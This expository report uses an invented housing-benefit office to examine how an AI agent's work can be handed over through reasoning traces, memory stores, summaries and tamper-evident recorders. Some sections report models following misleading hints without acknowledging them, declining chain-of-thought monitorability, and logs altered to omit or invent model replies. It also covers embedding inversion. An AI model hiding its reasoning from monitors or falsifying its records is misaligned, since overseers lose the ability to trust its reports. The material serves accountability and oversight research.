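Newer models do not show steady improvement. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did better than DeepSeek-R1 in Young's test, but the model card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a trace can detect misbehaviour, and *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents OpenAI's tests for it. The tests do not measure whether a trace explains an ordinary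 decision, but a model that can misbehave without its trace revealing it can presumably also apply an unwritten rule without mentioning it.

### What the provider hands over

Roytburg and colleagues excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash from their study because the providers' interfaces supplied only summaries of the reasoning traces. A city using such an interface can archive only those summaries. People find them easier to follow, but the city cannot check them against traces the provider withholds.

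Keeping only the agent's final answer, such as the text of a decision letter, would be worse. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint that had changed the answer, compared with 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Even keeping both can leave the hint unrecorded. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, and found that neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8 per cent of them.

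A provider can also encrypt the traces it sends, so the city's software can store them and return them to the model but nobody at the city can read them. Or it can keep the traces on its own servers and delete them after a set period. Once the service has ended, the city might still obtain a hidden or encrypted trace by agreement or through a court, but it can't recover a deleted one. A contract that promises "full logs" may not cover these traces unless it specifies whether the city gets the originals, in what form, and for how long after termination.

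The city could avoid the problem by running a model with public weights on its own computers and saving every trace. It would then have complete traces, but they would still be difficult to read and trust.

### Reasoning without text

All language models do some of their work in activations before they write each word, and some newer designs do more of it there. In latent reasoning, a model feeds activations back into itself instead of turning them into words. A related design, called recurrent depth or a looped Transformer, passes activations through the same layers several times before the model writes each word. A text log would not include these steps, and saved activations would be hard to interpret.

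Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial product, used recurrent depth, so that part of its reasoning was not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that the original report, in The Information, had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique. Astra still writes a reasoning trace. Astra's lower monitorability does not by itself show how much of the reasoning has moved out of the text, since other changes in training could also make a trace less informative.

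### Keeping reasoning readable, and the possible cost

Pachocki also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. It called readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity" for AI safety and asked for standard ways to measure it. Some of that has happened. Emmons and colleagues published their judge's instructions and recommend that developers use them before releasing a model. OpenAI has released test data and code so that other developers can report monitorability, and has added results for several older models to their published documentation. Measurement alone has limits, since OpenAI reported the decrease in the Astra figures and released the model anyway.

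Developers could go further and train models to write readable traces. Roytburg and colleagues suggest rewarding legibility alongside correct answers. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their own scores, because a model could learn to satisfy the judge without making its traces easier for people to follow. Transfer utility has a similar weakness, since a trace that states the answer in its first line would help a small model a lot. Roytburg and colleagues therefore use a second measure that is low when the useful information arrives all at once.

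The main objection to such training is that readable reasoning may make models less capable. Sullivan and Koller report that when DeepSeek's researchers penalised an early version of DeepSeek-R1 for mixing languages, its traces became more readable but its performance fell. They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn.

That proof is weaker support than it sounds, because their definition of drift covers the final answer as well as the trace. A model that earns the highest possible reward always gives the single most likely answer, whereas people sometimes give others, so the model counts as having drifted even if its trace is in plain English. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that writes human-like reasoning and then gives the right answer must be using the words in a new sense. This reply is weak for housing benefit,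 because trained caseworkers can usually reason their way to the right decision. Sullivan and Koller have not tested this part of their theory by experiment.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend leaving the trace to help the model and producing a separate explanation for people. When they trained small models on different kinds of trace, the original DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the best results for three models out of four, although people found them the hardest to follow. In the benefits office, the explanation could be a short note on each claim, written in terms a caseworker uses. The note could leave out the real reason, just as a trace can, so the city would have to test a sample of notes with varied claims while the agent was still running.

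## Agent memory in embeddings, databases and summaries

A reasoning trace covers only one piece of work, so agents use agent memory to carry facts from one session to the next. Agent memory is information that software saves outside the model's weights and later puts back into the context window. In the invented housing-benefit office, it could hold much of what the caseworkers need on Monday, including what each tenant has promised to pay and which hostels have an exception to the tenancy-agreement rule. Whether the caseworkers can use it depends on what form the software saves it in and who runs the store.

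### How an agent stores and finds a memory

Suppose a manager tells an agent, "For St Anne's hostel, accept a letter from the hostel manager instead of a tenancy agreement." The memory software first selects what to keep, usually with a language model, and may then rewrite it. Mem0, a commercial memory product, reduces conversations to short standalone facts, while some other systems keep the original words.

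Next, an embedding model turns the text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The software saves the embedding, along with metadata such as the date, the claim number and the manager's name, in a vector database, which is built to search embeddings. It usually saves the text there too.

When a St Anne's resident applies for benefit some weeks later, the software turns a description of the claim into another embedding, called the query, and looks for stored embeddings that are close to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

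cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists. To get a · b, the software multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds the results. The length of a, written ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when their directions are unrelated.

Lists of three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the query is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the store holds two memories. The hostel exception is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a general instruction to send claims with missing documents back to the tenant is (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three lists have a length of 1, so the bottom of the formula is 1 and the score equals the top. The exception scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the general instruction scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The exception scores higher, so the software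 puts it into the context window and the agent accepts the manager's letter.

### Readable text, unpredictable use

Suppose the next resident's claim describes the same situation in other words. It says that the tenant has no tenancy agreement and has attached a note from a Mr Ellis, but it doesn't mention a hostel. The query is now (0, 0.8, 0.6), so the exception scores 0.64 and the general instruction 0.96. If the software fetches only the best match, the agent doesn't receive the exception and sends the claim back.

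The exception remains in the database in plain English, where anyone at the city could read it. But they couldn't tell from the text which claims the software would retrieve it for, because that depends on how each claim is worded, what else is in the store, and how many memories the software fetches at once.

Real systems fetch more than one memory, but they also search through thousands. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 memory systems and two simpler methods on several sets of test questions. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the score for correct answers with plain embedding search fell from 37.1 to 7.4 out of 100 as the relevant remark lay further in the past. A-MEM, a system that links related notes, did better with distant remarks, but its first ten results included the necessary evidence only 85.9 per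 cent of the time. Embedding search tends to miss distant remarks, such as an exception that a manager agreed two years ago.

Anyone with the embedding model and the search settings can repeat the calculation and confirm that the exception scored 0.64. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (Lacasse, Hatier and Baker, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in objecting that closeness between embeddings explains nothing a person can verify. But the numbers don't show why the model placed those two texts where it did, so people can't predict the score for the next claim without running the calculation.

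The caseworkers can use the text of the exception to apply it correctly from Monday onwards, but they can't tell from it whether the agent had been applying it. Some St Anne's residents may be waiting because the agent wrongly sent back their claims, and nothing in the store identifies them. A log of which memories the software fetched for each claim would narrow the search to the claims in which the agent never saw the exception. But the agent may also have wrongly sent back claims in which it did see the exception, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its context window.

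### Who holds the text

The simplest case for a successor is a store that keeps the text beside the embedding, on the city's own computers. The caseworkers can ignore the embeddings and read the text. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, tested six memory systems and described how each was set up:

| System | Where memories are stored | How the agent finds them | Embedding model |
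|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | ChromaDB, a vector database | Embedding similarity | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
| LangMem | JSON files, a structured text format | Embedding similarity | text-embedding-3-small |
| Nemori | Files and ChromaDB | Embeddings and keyword search | text-embedding-3-small |
| Mem0 | Provider's cloud service | Proprietary interface | Managed by provider |
| MemoBase | Provider's cloud service | Proprietary interface | Managed by provider |
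| MemoryOS | Provider's cloud service | Proprietary interface | Managed by provider |

With LangMem, someone at the city could open the files in a text editor. With the last three systems in this set-up, the city can send a question to the provider's interface and get back the memories that the provider's software selects, but it can't see the database, the embedding model or the ranking. If a tenant's repayment plan doesn't come back, the caseworker can't tell whether the plan is missing from the store or ranked too low. Zhou and colleagues describe the general designs of Mem0 and MemoryOS, from which the city could learn how such systems work, but not which facts the service holds on the city's 12,000 claims. When the account closes, the city loses access to the memories unless the contract gives it a right to export them.

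Lacasse and colleagues make a similar complaint about Dreaming, the feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT that builds a profile of each user from past conversations. They say users can neither inspect the profile nor take it elsewhere. They are promoting a rival design and did not test Dreaming.

Even a store on the city's own disks can depend on a supplier. The same model has to embed both the query and the stored memories, because another model would give the same sentence a different list of numbers. If the city uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and OpenAI withdraws it, the city can no longer search the old embeddings. This is a nuisance if the city has kept the text, since software can run every memory through a new model, but otherwise the city is left with only the old embeddings.

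Some systems have no lasting store. Zhou and colleagues list several, including MEM1 and MemAgent, that keep their memory only in the model's working context. If the provider stops such an agent without saving that context, there is no memory left to hand over.

### Recovering text from embeddings alone

A provider might delete the text and keep only the embeddings, to save space or in the belief that this protects tenants' privacy. Trying to recover the text from the embeddings is called embedding inversion. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) reports the standard early result. The researchers trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. They then repeatedly embedded the guess, compared the result with the original embedding and had the model correct the guess. This method recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages (a sentence or two) exactly, and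 it also recovered patients' names from clinical notes. Exact recovery was much rarer for longer passages.

That method requires training a separate model for each embedding model and being able to run the embedding model many times. Two papers from 2025 relax these requirements but recover less. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, needs no training for the particular embedding model and recovers the main meaning of a text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, by Jha and colleagues, translates embeddings from an unknown model into the vector space of a known one. An attacker can then work out what sort of document each embedding came from and infer some facts about its contents.

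These are all privacy studies, in which an inversion counts as a success if it reveals something that should have stayed secret. It is valuable to an attacker to learn that a tenant owes the council money, but a caseworker has to know whether the tenant repays £30 or £50 and whether the instruction was to suspend payments or not to suspend them. The hostel exception, at about twenty words, is short enough for the favourable 2023 result to apply if the embedding model is still available. A case history of several pages is too long. The office could use recovered text to decide which tenants to telephone first, but it would be reckless to pay or refuse anyone based on it.

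Some systems store memory in a form even less accessible than an embedding. Zhou and colleagues describe MemoRAG, which compresses documents into the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. They note that such memories are hard to interpret and that an operator can't easily correct a single fact in them. The inversion studies tested ordinary text embeddings, so their results don't apply to these memories.

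### Summaries that replace the record

A learned summary is a condensed account of past activity that a model writes and later uses in place of the original record. Models often write one because the context window is filling up. In context compaction, the software has the model summarise the session so far, removes the original text from the window and continues from the summary. Systems differ in what they do with the removed text. Letta, a memory system, moves older messages into searchable storage. MemAgent rewrites a single note of fixed size, for example 1,024 tokens, after every block of text it reads. Each version replaces the one before, so a fact left out of one version cannot be recovered in a later one.

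In an invented repayment record, Ms Okafor owes £600 and pays £30 a month. The office accepts payment up to the 10th because her wages arrive on the 7th. An officer, Mr Patel, first turned down £20 a month, then agreed to this plan on 2 March after seeing her payslip. A model might summarise the record as "Ms Okafor is repaying her debt at £30 a month", which is accurate and easy to read. But the summary omits the later payment date, so a caseworker who relies on it will treat her as in default on the 8th. It also omits the reason for that date and the name of the officer who could confirm it.

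Other errors arise when software consolidates memories across cases. Many systems merge similar entries to save space. If St Anne's has a permanent exception and another hostel has one that ends in June, a merged entry might give both a permanent exception. A system can also overwrite an old fact with a new one. If the new fact is wrong, the correct one is no longer in the store.

Zhou and colleagues measured what summaries lose by running one system, LightMem, with three ways of storing the same conversations. One version kept the user's messages word for word, one kept a model-written summary of each session, and one removed filler words but kept the original phrasing. On LoCoMo, where they scored answers by how many words matched the correct answer, the original messages scored 38.9, the trimmed ones 38.6 and the summaries 15.6. On LongMemEval, a set of questions that draw on many separate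 sessions, the answer contained the exact correct phrase 26.0 per cent of the time with the original messages, 11.7 with the summaries and 10.7 with the trimmed text. Trimming barely lowered the score on LoCoMo, but on LongMemEval it lowered the score slightly more than summarising did. Exact names and dates mattered on LongMemEval, as exact dates and amounts do in a record of payments.

They found a similar pattern in MemOS, which can store memories quickly with little processing or have a model extract them more carefully. The careful setting raised the LongMemEval score slightly, from 20.7 to 22.3 per cent, but lowered the LoCoMo score from 40.8 to 5.0. They conclude that memory systems should keep context when storing memories and filter it later, when someone asks a question.

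These figures measure how well a language model answered questions from what the software fetched, not how well a person would. A caseworker with the complete original messages might score well above 26 per cent, because she could read the messages around a detail and notice that it matters. With only the summaries, she would be no more able than the model to recover a date they had left out.

### Facts that change

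In a benefits office, facts go out of date constantly. Uddin and colleagues built the Memora benchmark to test how memory systems handle such changes. It simulates conversations between an assistant and ten invented professionals over a week, a month or three months. In the three-month version, each person makes about 1,170 additions, updates and deletions on average, more than a third of which are updates or deletions. The system must then answer requests for things like a current to-do list or a recommendation that fits the person's latest tastes.

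Their score takes marks away for outdated information:

score = P − λ × (1 − F), with a minimum of 0

P is the share of required facts that appear in the answer, F is the share of outdated facts that the answer leaves out, and λ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated. Suppose someone asks about Ms Okafor's plan, and the answer should include four facts and omit one old figure, £50 a month. An answer that gives all four but also states £50 as current has P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 1/5, so it scores 0.8. That score is generous, because the answer leaves a caseworker to choose between two amounts.

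The six memory systems lost an average of 18.2 marks to outdated information in the one-week version and 29.5 in the three-month version, out of 300 across the three kinds of task. Uddin and colleagues also read 75 wrong answers. Outdated memories caused 16 of 25 bad recommendations, and fetching only part of the needed information caused 18 of 25 failures to recall facts. In one example, a project summary included the original objectives and deadlines but omitted the collaborators and risk assessment that the user had added later. People checked samples of the simulated conversations and the automatic marking, but the researchers did not ask anyone to take over an assistant's work using its memory store.

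Zhou and colleagues also tested systems on revised facts, using the relevant part of LongMemEval. The best system, Zep, gave an answer containing the correct phrase 44.4 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent for Mem0. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat and Mansour, 2026) describes a difference between the two that matters for a handover. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Mem0 overwrites or deletes the old one, which destroys the evidence of how the fact changed. Zep keeps the old fact with its dates and marks it as no longer valid. The systems differ in many other ways, so this may not explain the gap in their scores. Zep took an average of 155 seconds of processing per query, including the time to build its memory, compared with under 4 seconds for LightMem. A provider that pays for computing time therefore has a reason to choose the cheaper design.

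An agent and the caseworker who takes over from it also need different things from old facts. An outdated figure of £50 in the context window could mislead the agent, so deleting it is reasonable. But if a tenant insists she was told £50, the caseworker needs the old figure and its date to settle the dispute. A store can meet both needs if it keeps the old value and labels it as superseded.

### Memory in plain files

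Some agents keep their memory in ordinary text files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a coding agent that builds a program over many sessions. It ends each session by recording what it has done in a progress file, and begins the next by reading that file and the code's change history. A separate list records which features work. An engineer can read all of this without special software and can check the progress file against the change history.

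In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a short file for each claim and a list of all claims with their status. These would easily pass the test of legibility, but they could be incomplete because they hold only what the agent wrote down. Ms Okafor's payment date could be missing from them as easily as from any other learned summary. Because the agent's next session has the same training and instructions, it can also make do with shorthand that a caseworker might not understand. Anthropic used the method to build software and did not report a trial in which people took over the work from the files.

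### Relational databases and logged retrieval

MOSS, the system that Lacasse and colleagues built, keeps memory in a relational database, which stores data in tables, and finds memories without embeddings. When text leaves the agent's context window of about 35,000 tokens, a second agent appends the full text to a plain-text file for that day and adds a row to the database with a summary, the time, the people mentioned, the topics and a rating of the emotional tone. To answer a question, the agent decides which of these fields matter, and the software turns its request into SQL, the standard language for querying tables. The database runs the query without a language model, so the same query on the same data always gives the same result. The system logs every call. If the agent judges the results inadequate, it can reformulate the request up to fifteen times.

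For a handover, the greatest advantage of tables may be that an SQL query returns every matching row, while a similarity search returns only the closest few memories. Lacasse and colleagues don't stress this. A caseworker could ask for all tenants with an active repayment plan, get 900 names and compare them with the accounts. This only works if the software has a column for repayment plans and has filled it in each time. MOSS didn't need such a column because it was built for a scholar's conversations and documents.

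The evidence for MOSS is about a year of daily use by one scholar, covering 110,183 conversation segments and a catalogue of 163,494 files, about 21,000 of them with summaries. During that time the system moved between AI suppliers and computers four times, counting its first version, and the memory survived. This is good evidence that the records don't depend on any one supplier. Lacasse and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't benchmarked the system or compared it with others. The scholar did read the records but, unlike a caseworker who has never met Ms Okafor, was reading about his or her own work and could fill gaps from memory.

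Lacasse and colleagues also claim that the logs always make it possible to reconstruct why the agent gave an answer. But the logs only show what the agent requested and received, not how the model used that material, and working that out involves the same difficulties as interpreting reasoning traces. The researchers also report that the summaries and other database entries answer most everyday questions without anyone opening the original text. This saves time, but an error in a summary can go unnoticed until somebody has reason to check it. Repeating the query may not expose the error, because it can return the same wrong summary every time.

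### Keeping the history of each fact

Orogat and Mansour propose a set of rules for memory called Governed Evolving Memory, or GEM. At any time t, the memory is

M = (D, S, P)

where D is the stored content, S is the set of links between items, and P is the set of policies that control changes. Each fact has a history instead of a single value, and each entry in the history consists of a value, a time and a source. Ms Okafor's repayment might have the entries (£50, 2 February, phone call) and (£30, 2 March, Mr Patel's note). An ordinary question gets £30. A question about the past can get both, with their sources.

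The links show what else a change may affect. If her repayment plan is linked to a hold on debt recovery, a change to the plan flags the hold for review where the policies require it. Orogat and Mansour distinguish these links from looser ones between related topics, so that one change doesn't trigger a review of everything. Each policy is an explicit rule with an event, a condition and an action, and the software rejects any change that would break one. A successor could therefore read the rules as well as the facts, which few other designs allow.

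Orogat and Mansour state six conditions that a correct memory must meet. Three of these are that an ordinary question must return the latest value, a change must trigger a check of the facts that depend on it, and old values must keep their sources. Their prototype, MemState, is meant to meet the first and third of these three by the way it stores data. But a language model still decides where each new fact belongs. If it files the £30 under another tenant, the software will preserve both tenants' histories and return £50 for Ms Okafor.

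The rules for forgetting could also cause trouble in a benefits office. In GEM, each item has a score that rises when someone retrieves it and falls when nobody does. As the score drops, the software first compresses the item's history, then hides the item from ordinary searches and finally archives its whole topic. If an exception affected one hostel every winter, its score would fall for most of the year, moving it toward the archive. Archived items can be recovered only by direct request, so a caseworker who had never heard of the exception couldn't retrieve it. A city using this design would need an export that included hidden and archived items, and a way to read the store without changing it, since every reading in GEM changes the scores.

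MemState shows that ordinary database software can support these ideas. Orogat and Mansour report no benchmark results and no trial with human readers. They propose a test of 500 exchanges to compare MemState with Mem0 and Zep. The test would check whether each system handles old values and dependent facts correctly, as well as whether its answers are right.

### Summaries that point back to their sources

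The easiest improvement is to keep the original record and link every statement in a summary to the passage it came from. In MOSS, for example, the rows for conversation segments link back to the daily text files. In the benefits office, the line "Ms Okafor is repaying £30 a month" would link to Mr Patel's note of 2 March, where a caseworker would find the later payment date.

If it takes two minutes to follow a link and compare the linked record with the summary, one caseworker could check all 900 repayment plans in 30 hours. Without links, reading into each file for 20 minutes would take 300 hours. The two-minute figure is a guess, and none of the studies of these systems timed people doing this check.

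Links help the office find errors in what a summary includes, but not repayment plans that the summary leaves out, because those plans have no line to attach a link to. To find them, the office has to search the original records for signs of an agreement, such as regular payments of the same amount from a tenant with no plan listed.

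## Flight data recorders and the ethical black box

Agent memory contains only what the software selected for later use, often in condensed form. An event recorder saves an entry at fixed intervals or at every action, whether or not anyone expects to need it. Aircraft have carried such recorders since 1958, and researchers have designed versions for robots and, more recently, AI agents, mainly to help investigators find out how something went wrong. The caseworkers in the invented housing-benefit office would have to use the same kind of record to continue working on 12,000 claims.

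### How a flight data recorder works

A flight data recorder stores measurements from an aircraft's instruments, with the date and time of each, in a unit built to survive a crash. Early models recorded navigation data, the positions of control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones record more than 1,000 different values, including the condition of components and the heading, speed and altitude set on the autopilot, as Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) note in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*.

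A flight data recorder has a fixed amount of storage. Once it is full, the recorder writes each new measurement over the oldest one, so it always holds the most recent measurements. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical length of 17 to 25 hours for flight data. The event data recorder in a car, which works on the same principle, may keep as little as 30 seconds.

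A separate device, the cockpit voice recorder, captures the pilots' conversation and engine noise. In the United States, recorders had to keep only the last two hours of audio until the Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the minimum to 25 hours for new aircraft. The rule covers commercial aircraft built on or after 16 May 2025 that have room for 30 or more passengers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026). Other new aircraft follow in 2027 and 2029, depending on size and weight, as Flying's *FAA Sets New Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard* reports. The regulator counted more than a dozen accidents and incidents since 2003 in which the recorder had overwritten useful audio before investigators reached the aircraft, according to Airways' *U.S. Mandates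 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders*.

Aviation also separates the people who operate the aircraft from those who read the recorder. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares AI records to this arrangement, in which the manufacturer seals the device and an independent investigator later opens it under supervision. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues add that information collected in a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish a pilot or sue an airline. This makes staff more willing to speak openly.

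### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. They argued that investigators would need its data to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without such a device. They called it "ethical" because they thought it would be unethical for a robot not to have one.

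The draft standard that followed in 2022 applies to social robots, which work among people as carers, toys or guides. It describes software that can run inside the robot's controller or on a computer connected to it. The software keeps three types of record:

| Record type | Number kept | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | The robot's name and manufacturer, the recorder's name and version, and the name and contact details of a responsible person |
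| Data data | One | How many robot records the device holds, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and where the next one goes |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Sensor readings, motor commands and positions, battery level, sound clips, camera images, users' commands, the robot's replies and its decisions |

Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues hope that a robot could use the record to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge that the robot would break this rule by reading its own recorder.

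The robot records are numbered from 1 to n, where n depends on the storage. After writing record n, the software returns to record 1 and overwrites it. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents. If a fault changes a character, repeating the calculation gives a different code. The draft calls for a non-cryptographic checksum, which doesn't protect against deliberate edits because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

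The decision field holds a four-digit code and a text reason. In the draft's example, a robot records a left turn as code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". The whole field is optional, and a manufacturer that includes it may leave the reason blank. The draft also lets each manufacturer or operator decide what the codes mean. A benefits agent could therefore follow the same rules and record its decision only as "0020", which a caseworker couldn't interpret without the provider's list of codes.

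### How soon the old records disappear

The period that a recorder covers depends on its storage and on how much it writes:

seconds covered = storage in bytes ÷ (bytes per record × records per second)

A gigabyte (a billion bytes) holds about 23 days of 500-byte records written once a second. The draft suggests a record every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors, which would double this to about 46 days. The draft's example also includes a 307,200-byte camera image every ten seconds, and these images alone would fill the gigabyte in about nine hours or less.

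Ms Okafor, the tenant in the invented repayment record, agreed on 2 March to repay £600 over 20 months at £30 a month. A one-gigabyte recorder that started writing that day would begin to overwrite the agreement around 25 March. If the AI service ended on 2 October, the recorder would hold data only from about 9 September onwards. The caseworkers would find her £30 payment of 10 September, but not the repayment plan it was part of.

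The city could easily buy enough storage for all seven months, which would take a little over 9 GB. But somebody would then have to find the agreement among about 18 million records.

### A mock accident and what its investigators could tell

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident used to try out a black box. In February 2024, volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory acted out a warehouse scene in which "Paul" wore a powered frame that helps a person's arms lift heavy boxes. Paul argued and scuffled with a colleague, "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Paul then went on lifting alone, against his manager's advice, until the frame stopped responding and a box hit him in the face. The organisers had planned the failure and caused it by disconnecting the power.

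The black box took 12 readings every second. Four came from sensors on the muscles of Paul's upper arms, two were the resulting signals to the elbow motors, and six gave the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. A minor fault on the day prevented the black box from capturing any muscle-sensor data.

Two volunteer investigators who had not seen the accident inspected the scene and the frame, interviewed six people and then read the data. They had high confidence about Paul's accident because every reading dropped to zero when he fell, which indicated a loss of power. They had low confidence about the scuffle. The data showed no movement of the frame's arms at the time, so Paul might not have pushed Mike, but they couldn't be sure without the muscle readings.

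A broken recorder could also have produced the zeros, so the investigators suggested adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot has power and is working. A benefits recorder would need one too. Without a heartbeat, three days with no entries for a tenant could mean either that nothing happened on her claim or that the recorder stopped.

The investigators also struggled to understand the muscle and control data. Neither was an expert on exoskeletons, and they wanted software that could plot the readings over time or play them back as an animation. They warned that a data log can be persuasive and misleading because it covers only part of what happened. The researchers conclude that the black box played a critical part. But they ran the accident only once and had no second team working without the recorder, so the exercise can't show how much the data added to the interviews.

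### Recorders for software agents

A software agent has no motors or muscle sensors, so a recorder captures its tool calls and their results. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, save eight kinds of information about each action. Suppose a benefits agent wants to raise a tenant's payment. The recorder saves:

- the change the agent proposed
- which automatic checks the software applied, and their results
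- who approved the change, when, and what request that person saw
- the command the software actually ran
- what changed as a result
- which documents and earlier results the agent had used
- which versions of the agent and its tools were running
- which other agent, if any, had asked for the work.

They deliberately leave out the model's reasoning. Reasoning traces differ between providers and versions and can contain private information, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. The approval entry is therefore a caseworker's best way to find out the reason, because it names a person she can ask.

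In tests on simulated work, the recorder stored 512 bytes per event and typically added about 48 microseconds to each. An office whose agents made 20,000 tool calls a day would produce under 4 GB of entries a year, so it would have little need to overwrite them. Long letters and scanned documents would take extra space.

Separate labelled fields also make the log easier to search. The researchers planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the automatic check that had evaluated a particular action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the labelled fields returned just the correct one. The researchers chose the questions themselves and used no outside investigators. A caseworker who needs to find every change to one tenant's payments would still benefit for the same reason.

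*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that stores each agent run as a folder of ordinary files, called a Run Capsule. By default it keeps the complete text sent to the model and the complete reply, so it preserves more than Agent Flight Recorder does. The saved text can include sensitive information about tenants, and the recorder's scanner for passwords and similar secrets misses several common types. People can check a capsule without contacting the company that made it, but older versions of the software reject newer capsules.

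If part of the recorder fails, the agent keeps working, and a file in the capsule records that events are missing. This partly solves the problem of the ambiguous zeros, but it covers only failures that the recorder detects.

NovaFabric can also replay a run. Its "mocked" mode reruns the recorded program with the saved model replies and tool results instead of requesting new ones. If the program makes a call that has no saved reply, the replay stops. An investigator could use this mode to go through a disputed decision step by step. The replay can't process a new payslip, because no saved reply exists for a document the agent never received. The report on NovaFabric describes the software's design and contains no new experiments, so it doesn't show how well people understand a capsule.

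### How a hash chain works

Both recorders use a hash chain to reveal later changes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

previous-hash field of entry i = H(entry i − 1)

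Here H is the hash function. With invented four-character hashes in place of the real ones, which have 64, Ms Okafor's record would grow like this:

1. The recorder writes entry 1, "2 March: Ms Okafor to repay £30 a month". Its hash is 7c1e.
2. It writes entry 2, "10 March: £30 received; previous hash 7c1e". The hash of this whole entry is b204.
3. It writes entry 3, "10 April: £30 received; previous hash b204", and continues in the same way.

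If someone later changes £30 to £50 in entry 1, that entry's hash becomes, say, e95a. Entry 2 still contains the original hash, 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates entry 1's hash sees that the two no longer match. Putting e95a into entry 2 changes that entry's hash and breaks the match with entry 3. To hide the edit, the forger has to rewrite every later entry.

The last entry in a hash chain has no later entry to protect it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries, the chain alone revealed nine of the changes but missed the one at the end of the log. A provider that controls the entire log can also recalculate all the hashes to produce a false but consistent history. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that relying on a log that stays under the operator's control still requires trusting the operator.

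The remedy is to give someone else a copy of a recent hash. Agent Flight Recorder combines the hashes of 100 events at a time into a single code and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger that no one company controls. The researchers estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks. In their tests, they used the published codes to detect every rewritten history. A city and its provider could use a simpler method, such as emailing the latest hash to the city's auditor each evening. The provider could still rewrite entries made since the last email without being detected, but the auditor could detect changes to earlier ones.

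### True and complete when written

A hash chain protects an entry from the moment the recorder writes it. If the agent agreed to £30 and the recorder wrote £50, the chain preserves the wrong amount. If the recorder wrote nothing, the next entry follows the previous one, and all the hashes match.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with aider, a program that runs a coding agent and records what it does. They added a hash chain and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

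Records also go wrong without sabotage. SWE-agent, a similar program that Dai and colleagues ran as released, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the program rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, the records of 19 out of 28 runs were missing replies for this or one other reason, yet each record looked orderly and complete.

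Careful reading is a poor safeguard against altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, in ways meant to be hard to spot, and showed people and AI models the altered and unaltered copies. One of the better models flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent and 10 per cent.

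A second, independent record worked much better. The researchers logged everything that passed between the program and the model from outside the program, then compared that log with the program's own record. The program had left out any item that appeared only in the outside log and made up any that appeared only in its own record. In the strictest test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model's supplier had also stored copies of every call, which matched the outside log exactly. If the city's provider buys its model from another company, that company may already hold a second record.

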